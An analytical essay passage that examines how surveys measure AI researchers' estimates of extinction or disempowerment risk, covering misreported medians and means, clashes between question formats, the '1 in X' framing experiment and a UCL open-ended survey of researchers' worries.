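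Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* mixed up two versions of the question. It opens with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but 5% was the median for the general version, which doesn't mention control. The median for the version about losing control was 10%. Gizmodo also reports that roughly half of the optimists gave human extinction a "non-zero" chance. In fact, 48% of them gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the share who gave those outcomes any chance was probably higher.

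Other reports confused the median with the mean. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the full question, including disempowerment, but gives 5% as the "mean prediction" for both the general and the 100-year versions. The means were 16.2% and 14.4%, about three times as high. The trade publication IT Brew also left out disempowerment, reporting an "average estimate of 5%" for AI causing human extinction. "Average" can loosely cover a median, but most readers will take it as the mean.

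Leaving out disempowerment makes researchers sound more worried about extinction than their answers show, while calling the median a mean hides how worried some of them are. These errors have opposite effects, but they don't necessarily cancel out.

Even some reports based on the "extremely bad" question misstated the results. About 58% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 5% chance. Business Insider reported that 58% put the threat at "around 5%", although most of them had answered 10% or more. Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* kept the "or greater" but described the outcome as an "extinction-level event".

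Grace told New Scientist, in a remark the Washington Examiner repeated, that the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact percentage. On that view, the choice between 5% and 10% matters little, since neither is minuscule. Leaving out "disempowerment" still matters, because a researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 10% chance may consider the risk of extinction itself minuscule.

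## Why the two kinds of question do not fit together

Nearly everyone who took the 2023 survey answered both the five-category question and one of the direct questions. Comparing the two answers might show what respondents meant when they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance. If they gave extinction or disempowerment about the same chance, they presumably had mostly those outcomes in mind. The medians support this interpretation, but the means contradict it.

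### The inference from the medians

Grace first made this argument from the 2022 medians. In a post that AI Impacts published in March 2023, she guessed that a lot of the "extremely bad" category was "pointing at human extinction levels of disaster".

Grace and colleagues repeated the argument in the preprint of the 2023 results. They wrote that the answers to the two kinds of question were close, which "might suggest" that most of the "extremely bad" answers referred to extinction or disempowerment rather than something less severe.

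Subtracting one answer from the other works for a single person. Suppose Ana gives extinction or disempowerment an 8% chance and "extremely bad" outcomes a 9% chance. If she considers both extinction and disempowerment extremely bad, and is sure that HLMI will exist, they account for 8 of her 9 percentage points. That leaves 1 point for other extremely bad outcomes that humanity survives, such as a war that kills a billion people.

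Both versions of the argument are tentative, but the preprint's summary of results is less so. In it, Grace and colleagues say that a majority of participants gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 5% chance, and that this result was consistent across "four different questions". Only three of those questions mention disempowerment. The fourth, the five-category question, can be counted with them only if the inference is right.

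### What happens with the means

Ana's subtraction should also work for averages. If extinction and disempowerment are only some of the outcomes that count as extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" should be larger than the mean for extinction or disempowerment, and the difference should be the probability of extremely bad outcomes that humanity survives.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 14% | 9% |
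| Mean for extinction or disempowerment (general version) | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Left over for survivable outcomes | −1.7 points | −7.2 points |

A probability can't be negative, so the subtraction doesn't work. If a packed suitcase weighed 9 kilograms and its contents weighed 16 on another scale, you would conclude that at least one scale was off or that someone had weighed different things, not that the suitcase itself weighed nothing.

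The small shortfall in 2022 could be due to chance, but the one in 2023 is too large. Answers between 0% and 100% with a mean of 9% can have a standard deviation of at most about 29 points, so with 2,704 answers the standard error of the mean is at most 0.55 points. For the general version it is at most 0.63 points, so the standard error of the gap between the two means is at most 0.84 points. The gap is more than eight times its standard error.

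The medians don't show the problem because the answers differ mostly at the high end. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, while 47% gave extinction or disempowerment at least that much on the general version. The gap is wider for the control version, where a quarter of the people who answered it gave 29% or more, but only one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes 25% or more.

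The LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* calls these numbers "a direct contradiction" and recommends reporting them as a median of 5% to 10% "depending on framing" and a mean of 9% to 19%. Giving ranges is more honest than picking one number. But these ranges imply that all four questions roughly measure the same thing, even though the 9% comes from a question with a different outcome and starting assumption.

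### Could disasters without HLMI fill the gap?

Unlike the five-category question, the general version also covers worlds where HLMI never arrives. The missing 7.2 points may come from those worlds, and that would reconcile the answers.

It is possible to work out how dangerous those worlds would have to be:

1. Each respondent's probability of extinction or disempowerment has two parts, one from worlds where HLMI exists at some point and one from worlds where it never does. The two parts have a combined mean of 16.2%.
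2. In worlds with HLMI, extinction and disempowerment should count as extremely bad. Respondents gave all extremely bad outcomes in those worlds a mean of 9%. So the first part is at most 9 points, even if HLMI is certain to exist and nothing else is extremely bad.
3. The second part must therefore be at least 16.2 − 9 = 7.2 points.
4. Suppose respondents on average give HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing. The worlds without it then have a total probability of 10%, and AI must end or permanently disempower humanity in at least 7.2 of those 10 points. That is a risk of at least 72%.

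The true minimum is probably higher. If every respondent gave HLMI a 90% chance, worlds with HLMI could contribute at most 90% of the 9 points, or 8.1. Another 8.1 points would have to come from worlds without HLMI, where the risk would be at least 81%.

AI Impacts asked when HLMI would arrive but not how likely it was ever to exist, so the 90% is only an illustration. The simpler calculation gives these results for each direct question:

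| | General | Control | 100-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer in 2023 | 16.2% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Minimum from worlds without HLMI | 7.2 points | 10.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Minimum risk in those worlds if HLMI has an 80% chance | 36% | 52% | 27% |
| Minimum risk in those worlds if HLMI has a 90% chance | 72% | Impossible (104%) | 54% |

A lower chance of HLMI makes the figures less extreme, but they are still odd. If everyone gives HLMI the same chance, the 16.2% is a weighted average of the risk with HLMI and the risk without it. The risk with HLMI is at most 9%, so the risk without it must be more than 16.2%. Researchers would then have to think humanity is in greater danger from AI if machines never outdo people at everything than if they do.

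Someone could consistently believe this, because an early disaster would prevent HLMI. For example, a researcher might think that HLMI is bound to arrive unless AI wipes out humanity first. She would then put the risk of extinction in worlds without HLMI at 100%, because humanity has died out in all of them.

To produce the average answers, though, she would need to give weaker systems at least a 7.2% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity before HLMI arrives. The combined forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. A few decades of weaker AI would therefore have to be almost as dangerous as the whole future with HLMI, for which the same risk is at most 9%. The control version is even harder to explain, because the machines would have to be too weak to count as HLMI yet impossible for humans to control. A few respondents may well believe that, but it is hard to believe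 that it is the average view.

Step 2 can also fail because the five-category question is about the impact of *HLMI*, not of AI in general. Suppose a weaker system permanently took power from humans and built HLMI a century later. A respondent might reasonably say that HLMI did little harm, because humans had already lost control. Some of the missing points could therefore come from worlds with HLMI, but this again requires weaker systems to do much of the damage.

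### Other explanations for the higher direct answers

#### Categories that must sum to 100%

The two kinds of question also differ in format. Respondents must divide 100% among five categories on one and fill in a single blank on the other.

When people divide probability among a list of categories, they tend toward equal shares, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are split up. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*. For instance, if a forecaster gives separate chances for light rain and heavy rain, the two may add up to more than the chance she would have given for rain as a single category.

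An equal share is 20% when a question has five categories, but 50% when it asks directly whether an outcome will happen, because there are only two possibilities. Both formats should therefore pull a low estimate upward, but the direct question should pull it further.

This could have a large effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose 24% of respondents have no idea what to expect, so they put 20% in each of the five categories and answer 50% on the direct question. The other 76% average 5.5% for both "extremely bad" and the direct question. The mean would then be 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general version, which match the 2023 results.

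The real answers can't have followed this pattern exactly. The median for the general version was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 points, so no more than about a quarter of respondents answered above 24%. Around one in twenty answered 70% or more, which leaves at most about a fifth who could have answered 50%. Still, a weaker form of the same effect could explain much of the gap.

People also tend to find an outcome less likely when they see the alternatives spelled out. The five-category question lists four alternatives to "extremely bad", including "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", while respondents to a direct question have to think of the alternatives themselves. This too would make the direct answers higher.

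AI Impacts could test both effects by giving half of a future sample the usual five categories and the other half a single blank for the chance that HLMI turns out extremely badly. Both groups would judge the same outcome under the same assumption, so any clear difference between their answers would come from the format.

#### The place of each question in the survey

In 2023, the five-category question came on the third page and the direct question came at the end. Between the two, respondents had more reason to think about what could go wrong.

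AI Impacts reports that about half of the respondents, 1,322 people, answered questions about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that a highly capable machine will pursue exactly the goal people give it, even when that isn't what they want, and will try to keep itself running to achieve that goal. A similar number, 1,329, answered a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research. The examples of such research included "research on long-term existential risks from AI systems".

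Reading such things could raise people's estimates by giving them reasons to worry or making the danger easier to picture. But people who have just given a number may want to stay consistent with it, which could hold their estimates down.

The change between 2022 and 2023 hints that question order matters. In 2022, 559 people answered the five-category question and 536 finished the survey. These numbers are close, so the question probably came late, after most dropouts had left. That would put it closer to the direct questions than it was in 2023. The two means were also closer in 2022, at 14% for "extremely bad" and 15.7% for the general version of the direct question. In 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell by 5 points while the mean for the general version hardly moved.

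The other explanations do not easily account for the larger gap in 2023. The five categories, the definition of HLMI and the wording of the general version were the same in both years. If one of those had caused the whole gap, the gap should have been about as large in 2022. So few people answered the direct questions in 2022 that the gap could have grown by chance, but that would happen in only a few surveys out of a hundred. The wider pool of venues in 2023 could also have caused the growth, but this is unlikely because it would have had to lower one mean without lowering the other.

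#### Respondents who don't mind rule by AI

The subtraction also assumes that everyone thinks permanent disempowerment is extremely bad. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that the answers would be consistent if some people "believe that severe disempowerment is good". The commenter then withdrew the remark, having misread which questions the post was comparing, but the idea is still worth considering.

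A respondent might give a 40% chance to a future in which machines run the world and people live long, happy lives. He might count that future as "permanent and severe disempowerment" and also as "on balance good", or even "extremely good". He could then answer 40% on the direct question and 0% for "extremely bad" without contradicting himself.

Some researchers probably do think this way. But to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to place at least 7.2 of the 16.2 points, or 44% of the probability they give to extinction or disempowerment, in categories other than "extremely bad". The question's wording makes this less likely, because the disempowerment must be "similarly" severe to human extinction, and someone who pictures a pleasant life under machine rule may well decide that it doesn't qualify.

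#### Extinction in the distant future

The general version has no time limit, so it includes a future where AI helps people flourish for 50,000 years and then wipes them out. A respondent could count that as extinction caused by AI and still call the overall impact of HLMI extremely good.

The 100-year version of the question excludes this case, and its mean was still 14.4%, well above 9%. Respondents thinking of the distant future therefore account for at most about 2 of the 7.2 points. The same LessWrong commenter called it "far-fetched" that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away.

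None of these explanations rules out the others. Format and order seem the most likely main causes, because both would affect many respondents and neither requires unusual beliefs about AI. But the evidence for them is circumstantial, because AI Impacts didn't vary either one to test this comparison.

### Why matching medians don't mean matching answers

Even if the means had agreed as well as the medians, the inference would have had another weakness. It is about what individual people meant by "extremely bad", and a median describes only the middle of a group. Here are five invented respondents:

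| | "Extremely bad" | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | 30% | 0% |
| David | 10% | 1% |
| Emma | 5% | 5% |
| Farid | 1% | 10% |
| Greta | 0% | 30% |

Both columns have a median of 5% and a mean of 9.2%. From those figures alone, a reader might naturally conclude that these respondents mostly meant extinction or disempowerment when they answered the first question.

Only Emma's answers fit that conclusion. Carla and David are worried about extremely bad outcomes that humanity survives. Farid's and Greta's answers make sense only if they expect disasters without HLMI, don't think disempowerment is extremely bad, or changed their minds between the two questions.

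A within-person analysis would avoid this problem by comparing each respondent's two answers. Anyone can do this with the public data from 2023. The simplest version subtracts each person's direct answer from their answer for "extremely bad" and counts how many results are positive, negative or close to zero. Many results close to zero would support Grace's inference, while many large positive ones would show that survivable catastrophes made up much of the probability given to "extremely bad".

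The published totals show that some results must be negative. On the general version, 47% gave at least 10%, but only 38% did for "extremely bad". So about 9% or more of the people who got that version must have answered below 10% on the first question and at least 10% on the second. The real share could be far higher, because people who did the reverse offset them in the totals.

The same data could also help to separate the explanations, because each predicts a different pattern:

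| Explanation | What the answers should look like |
|---|---|
| Disasters without HLMI | The direct answer exceeds the "extremely bad" answer mostly among people who expect HLMI very late or never |
| No idea what to expect | The same people put 20% in each category and answer 50% on the direct question |
| Rule by AI isn't extremely bad | People with high direct answers put most of their probability in the two good categories |
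| Earlier questions raised concern | People who had just read Russell's argument give higher direct answers than those who hadn't |

The first test is possible because 1,714 respondents also forecast when HLMI would arrive, and some respondents answered timing questions with "never" or "infinity". The last test is especially useful because AI Impacts assigned many of the questions at random. If people who read Russell's argument gave clearly higher answers to the same direct question, the argument would probably be the cause.

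Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. The LessWrong post includes a request for more attempts to measure correlations between answers, such as which expectations go with which worries. In December 2024, AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced open-source code for analyzing the data and a new AI Impacts report by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The report is about when AI will be able to do people's work, not how badly things might go. AI Impacts plans to use the code for future surveys, so it could add the comparison when it publishes the 2024 results.

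A within-person analysis would still leave some doubt about what respondents meant, because two people who answer 5% to both questions may have different outcomes in mind. One might mean extinction both times, while the other might think of a worldwide dictatorship for the first question and a virus for the second. To tell them apart, AI Impacts would have to ask respondents what they were picturing.

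### Grace's later concession and the write-in answers

By October 2025, Grace was more cautious. She concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that neither kind of question shows which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may be only a small share of those outcomes.

The earlier inference was about extinction and disempowerment *together*, so this doesn't quite withdraw it. If most of the "extremely bad" probability were for disempowerment, the inference would be right even though literal extinction would be a small part of the total. But Grace now lists "other extremely bad scenarios" as a separate possibility of unknown size, which she had played down in her earlier guess.

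She also argues that for many purposes the distinction isn't important, because the outcomes are similarly terrible. But she worries that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" could mislead readers more than they might expect, if the word "extinction" makes them think of different causes from those that would lead to disempowerment. A reader may picture a virus or a robot army when the respondent was thinking of governments and companies gradually handing over decisions until they can't take them back.

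In the same FAQ, Grace still describes the 5% median as "robust across question variants". That is fair if it means only that the typical researcher does not dismiss the possibility of something terrible, since at least half of the respondents gave a chance of 5% or more on all four questions. The claim should not be extended to the size of the risk, since the means range from 9% to 19.4%, or to what respondents had in mind.

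Part of Grace's evidence that literal extinction is a small share comes from extra questions that AI Impacts gave a random subset of respondents, who could answer in their own words. Some commented on risks other than extinction, and Grace notes in a footnote that "a number of respondents" also mentioned outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. She doesn't quote the comments or give a count.

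The comments in the footnote are compatible with her original inference, because the direct questions are meant to cover outcomes as bad as extinction. The comments suggest that some respondents considered "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction. The comments about other risks are harder to interpret, because a respondent who wrote about unemployment or false information might have been describing an extremely bad outcome, or just something that worried them more than extinction did. Comparing each comment with the numbers the same person gave would help to settle which.

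## How answer format changes small probabilities

Even if a respondent has a specific outcome in mind, her "5%" may not mean one chance in twenty. Few people ever have to tell a 5% chance from a 0.05% chance, and she may write 5% for anything she considers very unlikely. In one experiment with members of the public, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers asked the question differently.

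### The "1 in X" experiment

The experiment grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, and his colleagues also asked 912 college graduates about the same risks to learn what ordinary people would say.

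The graduates first gave estimates much like those of the tournament's participants. Karger's team later showed the same group a list of ten events of known probability, such as a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After reading the list, the graduates filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction.

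| Median estimate | First survey | "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100 from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

These answers differ by nearly six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million). The first set had not looked odd, since both medians lay between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

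Karger's team changed two things at once, the format of the answer and the examples that came before it, so the results don't show which one mattered. The format could have had some effect by itself. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone with a fixed level of worry might therefore give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. But this effect alone is very unlikely to explain a drop from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million.

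The examples probably had a large effect on the answers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, Karger describes a later test in which his team removed the rarest events from the list. Several respondents then gave AI-caused extinction the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else they had just read about, in which case their answer depended on where the list ended.

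A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed an experiment to test whether the rare examples or the odds format does more to lower people's answers. One group would see rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as 1 in 6 for a die landing on five and 1 in 100 for dying in a car accident. The first group should give lower answers if the examples matter more, and the second group should if the format does.

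### Whether "5%" means "very unlikely"

The same thing could be happening in the Expert Survey. A researcher who thinks an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely may write 5% because it is a small number on a scale from 0 to 100. If enough respondents did this, the survey's median would reflect how people use percentages more than how dangerous they think AI is.

Even people who work on AI policy use such numbers loosely. According to Karger, when Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that this is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call techno-optimistic.

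Grace responds to the objection in the AI Impacts FAQ. She points out that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels that the answer should be a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. That is a good reply if respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. It doesn't cover respondents who have no number in mind, only a feeling that the outcome is very unlikely, and who have to pick a number to match. To them, 5% may seem a good fit.

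Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and she argues that it would be strange if all of them were also trying to express minuscule chances. It would also be strange if only the people who wrote 5% were confused, because then plenty of respondents would truly hold opinions above 10% and hardly any would hold one near 5%.

This argument is stronger for the mean than for the median. In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general version of the direct questions gave at least 10%. If the other 53% all meant practically zero, the median would drop from 5% to practically zero, while the mean would lose at most 5.3 points (53% of 10) and still be about 11%.

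Such a split between worried and dismissive researchers is plausible. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, shows the results of a survey that asked AI experts for the chance of extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The short time frame makes tiny numbers more natural, but some experts clearly hold opinions that a whole-number percentage can't express.

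The mean would be negligible as well only if the objection also applied to answers of 30% and 50%. That isn't impossible, since Khan's 15% suggests that people who consider themselves optimists can give fairly high numbers. But it would have to be true of a great many researchers, most of whom use statistics at work.

#### An effect that only one experiment has found

Grace also says she knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, which she calls "extreme and surprising". The experiment needs repeating. The test with the shortened list adds some evidence that examples influence answers, but the same team ran it, again with members of the public. As of September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the examples on experts or superforecasters.

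Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might make AI researchers less susceptible to the effect of answer format. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected something similar for the tournament's experts, most of whom already had considered views. Both suggestions are plausible, but another commenter pointed out that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If researchers' answers fell by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, a 5% chance would become 1 in 20,000.

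#### People who have thought more about AI

Grace's weakest argument is about respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. She reasons that if examples of rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, these respondents should already have come across some and cut theirs. But their answers were similar to, or somewhat higher than, those of people who had thought less about it.

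People choose how much to think about AI risk, and those who find it alarming have more reason to do so. Their high estimates may have prompted the extra thinking rather than held up under it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Again, this could be because learning about the arguments worries people or because worried people seek them out.

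More thought might even inflate an estimate. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, write that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Survey questions about human extinction ask people to think about such an event.

Following the same people as they think would be more informative. The tournament did this for four months, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, according to Karger, though the news at the time may have contributed. This supports Grace's conclusion better than her own comparison does, because the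 experts' estimate halved but didn't collapse after a long period of arguing about unlikely disasters.

### Which answers are closer to the truth

If AI researchers gave far lower answers after seeing examples, those answers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Someone can justify a figure like 1 in 30 million only if they are extremely sure of the reasoning behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an expert's calculated probability is the probability of an event assuming the argument is sound. When the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger than the calculated probability, the result is suspect.

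For example, suppose a researcher is 99.9% sure of her reasons for thinking that AI can't wipe out humanity, and thinks the risk is 1% if those reasons are wrong. The possibility of a mistake alone gives a risk of 0.1% of 1%, or 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times as high as 1 in 30 million.

A forecaster's track record helps little in choosing between a low estimate and a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor show this with two imaginary forecasters. One knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

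If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and exaggerating on those events barely affects the worse forecaster's score. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

Researchers can get around this by asking about rare events whose frequency they know and comparing each estimate with the true figure. Karger tried it informally on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She guessed that a person in the United States had less than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000.

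In this case, an example of a rare event *raised* the estimate and made it more accurate. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger didn't know whether examples help on average. He told Rodriguez and Harris that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on this subject, which had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts by September 2024. The early results suggested that some ways of asking about unlikely events produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger wasn't sure this would hold up.

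There is some evidence that people can make fine distinctions between small probabilities. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that geopolitical forecasts became less accurate when expressed in words or in too few categories, and that precise numbers helped most with very rare events such as mass atrocities. A survey in which people mostly write 0, 1, 5 or 10 may therefore lose information.

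These results may not apply to extinction. Lightning deaths have a known rate, and geopolitical forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about human extinction. A format that improves guesses about bee stings might also improve guesses about AI, but nobody can check this directly.

### What the timeline questions add

The Expert Survey contains evidence of how much the way a question is asked affects AI researchers' answers. The 2023 forecasts described earlier were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor, so the second date was almost four times as far away as the first (93 years versus 24).

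Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. They suggest several causes besides the choice between "tasks" and "occupations". Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group may have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, even though they were told to consider only feasibility.

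The forecasts gave full automation a 10% chance of arriving by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, so its chance of arriving by 2047 must have been between 10% and 50%. HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Changing the question therefore changed the probability by a factor of five at most, compared with 600,000 for the graduates in the "1 in X" experiment.

That is only partly reassuring, because respondents thought HLMI and full automation quite likely, and a probability of 50% has much less room to change than one that might be anywhere between 5% and one in a billion. Respondents also didn't see a list of rare events before answering. The timeline questions show that researchers' estimates are unreliable, but they don't show how far the smallest estimates could fall.

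Both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The date for HLMI moved by 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation by 48 years, from 2164 to 2116. Even a reader who didn't know which question to trust could conclude that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

### If every answer were ten times too high

Estimates of AI risk could be useful in the same way, even if their level is wrong. The table shows what would happen to the 2023 results for the general version if every respondent had given ten times their true estimate.

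| | As reported | Divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 1.6% |
| Control version's mean relative to the general version's | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Change in the mean since 2022 | Up by about 3% of its value | Up by about 3% of its value |
| Share giving at least 10% | 47% | 5% or less |

Dividing every answer by ten preserves rankings and relative changes but lowers the share of respondents who meet the 10% threshold. Only someone who had originally answered 100% would still be at 10%, and no more than about one respondent in twenty answered above 70%.

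Comparisons are valid only if everyone exaggerates small probabilities by the same factor. If people with less training in statistics exaggerate more, a difference between two groups of respondents may reflect their training instead of their opinions. Comparisons between years are safer, since AI Impacts asked similar people the same questions in the same format.

The graduates' answers somewhat support this idea. In the first survey, their median for extinction from AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause (2% against 5%). With the "1 in X" format, it was 50% (1 in 30 million against 1 in 15 million). Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the ratio between them hardly changed.

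The five-category question can't be treated this way, because its answers must sum to 100%. If the mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes should have been 0.9%, the other 8.1 points belong in the remaining four categories, so at least one of their means was too low.

Arguments about what society should do usually depend on how large the risk is. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million deaths on average, and a 0.2% chance to 16 million. Either would justify heavy spending on prevention. A 1-in-30-million chance amounts to about 270 deaths, which would justify very little spending unless one also counts the people who would never be born.

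The comparison with aircraft safety also depends on how large the probability is. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning them before takeoff of a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. If the real figure were one in 100, the warning would still be alarming. If it were one in 6 million, as a 600,000-fold exaggeration would imply, most people would probably not worry.

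In the FAQ, Grace says the numbers should be treated as rough estimates, and that they matter partly because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The numbers would still count against that claim if they were ten times too high, because a typical researcher who gives extinction or disempowerment a 0.5% chance still isn't confident that AI is safe. If the typical answer really meant one in several million, the case against the claim would have to rest on the more worried minority, or on questions that don't involve probabilities. In 2023, for example, 70% of respondents to one such question said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it does now.

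## What researchers say when extinction is not mentioned

Asking for a probability of extinction makes people think about extinction. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London instead asked thousands of AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% mentioned existential risk.

The 3% is a share of the people who answered one survey, so it does not refute the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment, which is a probability given by the middle respondent to another survey. It can look like a refutation, though. In the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who sorted most of the answers, responds to the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

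### How the UCL team ran its survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues drew their sample from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had written papers posted there between January 2020 and February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. They emailed a random 99,516 of these people, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

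The sample is broader than that of the Expert Survey, which covers researchers who published at a few leading venues. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organizations.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
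| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. Critics quote 4%, which includes only the people in the final analysis.

The team first tried software to sort the written answers by topic, but found it unhelpful and read them instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the team then revised the list and applied it to the rest. The final version had 51 categories, and each answer could go into as many as three. These are the four most common ones and five that bear on extinction or loss of control:

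| Category | Share of answers | The team's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional use for harm |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human labor |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
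| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

The figure for existential risk is 3.4%, or about 126 people. The category shares add up to about 137% because many answers went into more than one category. The 3.4% therefore includes people who also mentioned other worries, and fewer may have named existential risk alone.

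### What the categories leave unclear

Like "extremely bad" in the Expert Survey, the existential risk category doesn't separate extinction from outcomes that humanity survives. It covers harm that is catastrophic *or* irreversible, so it could include a researcher who fears a terrible war that doesn't end humanity. A researcher who fears that people will permanently lose control over their future could be placed under disempowerment, or under alignment and control.

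The last five categories in the table total at most 12% of answers, and probably less because they overlap. Not everyone who gave these answers was thinking of extinction or anything like it. One answer in the "advanced AI" category reads, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Karanam acknowledges that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future systems.

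Some respondents with extinction in mind may also have been counted in the largest category, "malicious use". That category groups answers by the cause of harm, whereas "existential risk" groups them by severity. A researcher worried about terrorists designing a virus that kills everyone might write only "bad actors", and so might one worried about credit card fraud. Karanam found that few respondents who worried about misuse gave specific examples, so nobody can sort their answers by severity.

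Researchers seem to name causes even when they have time to explain. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on long interviews about AI systems that take over AI research. In 18 of them, participants said that such systems would amplify all the other risks of AI. That worry has no particular severity, because the other risks range from lost jobs to extinction. The interviewers raised the subject, so the interviews don't show how many researchers would have brought it up unprompted.

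### How one person can give both answers

Suppose a researcher called Hugo holds these views:

| Possible result of AI | Hugo's probability |
|---|---|
| False information badly distorts elections in his country within ten years | 90% |
| Most people in his profession lose their jobs within twenty years | 40% |
| Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |

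Hugo would answer 5% if AI Impacts asked him for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. If the UCL team asked which one thing worries him most, he would write "fake news", and the team would put his answer in the misinformation category. If every researcher answered as Hugo does, the Expert Survey's median would be 5%, and the share of UCL respondents naming existential risk would be zero.

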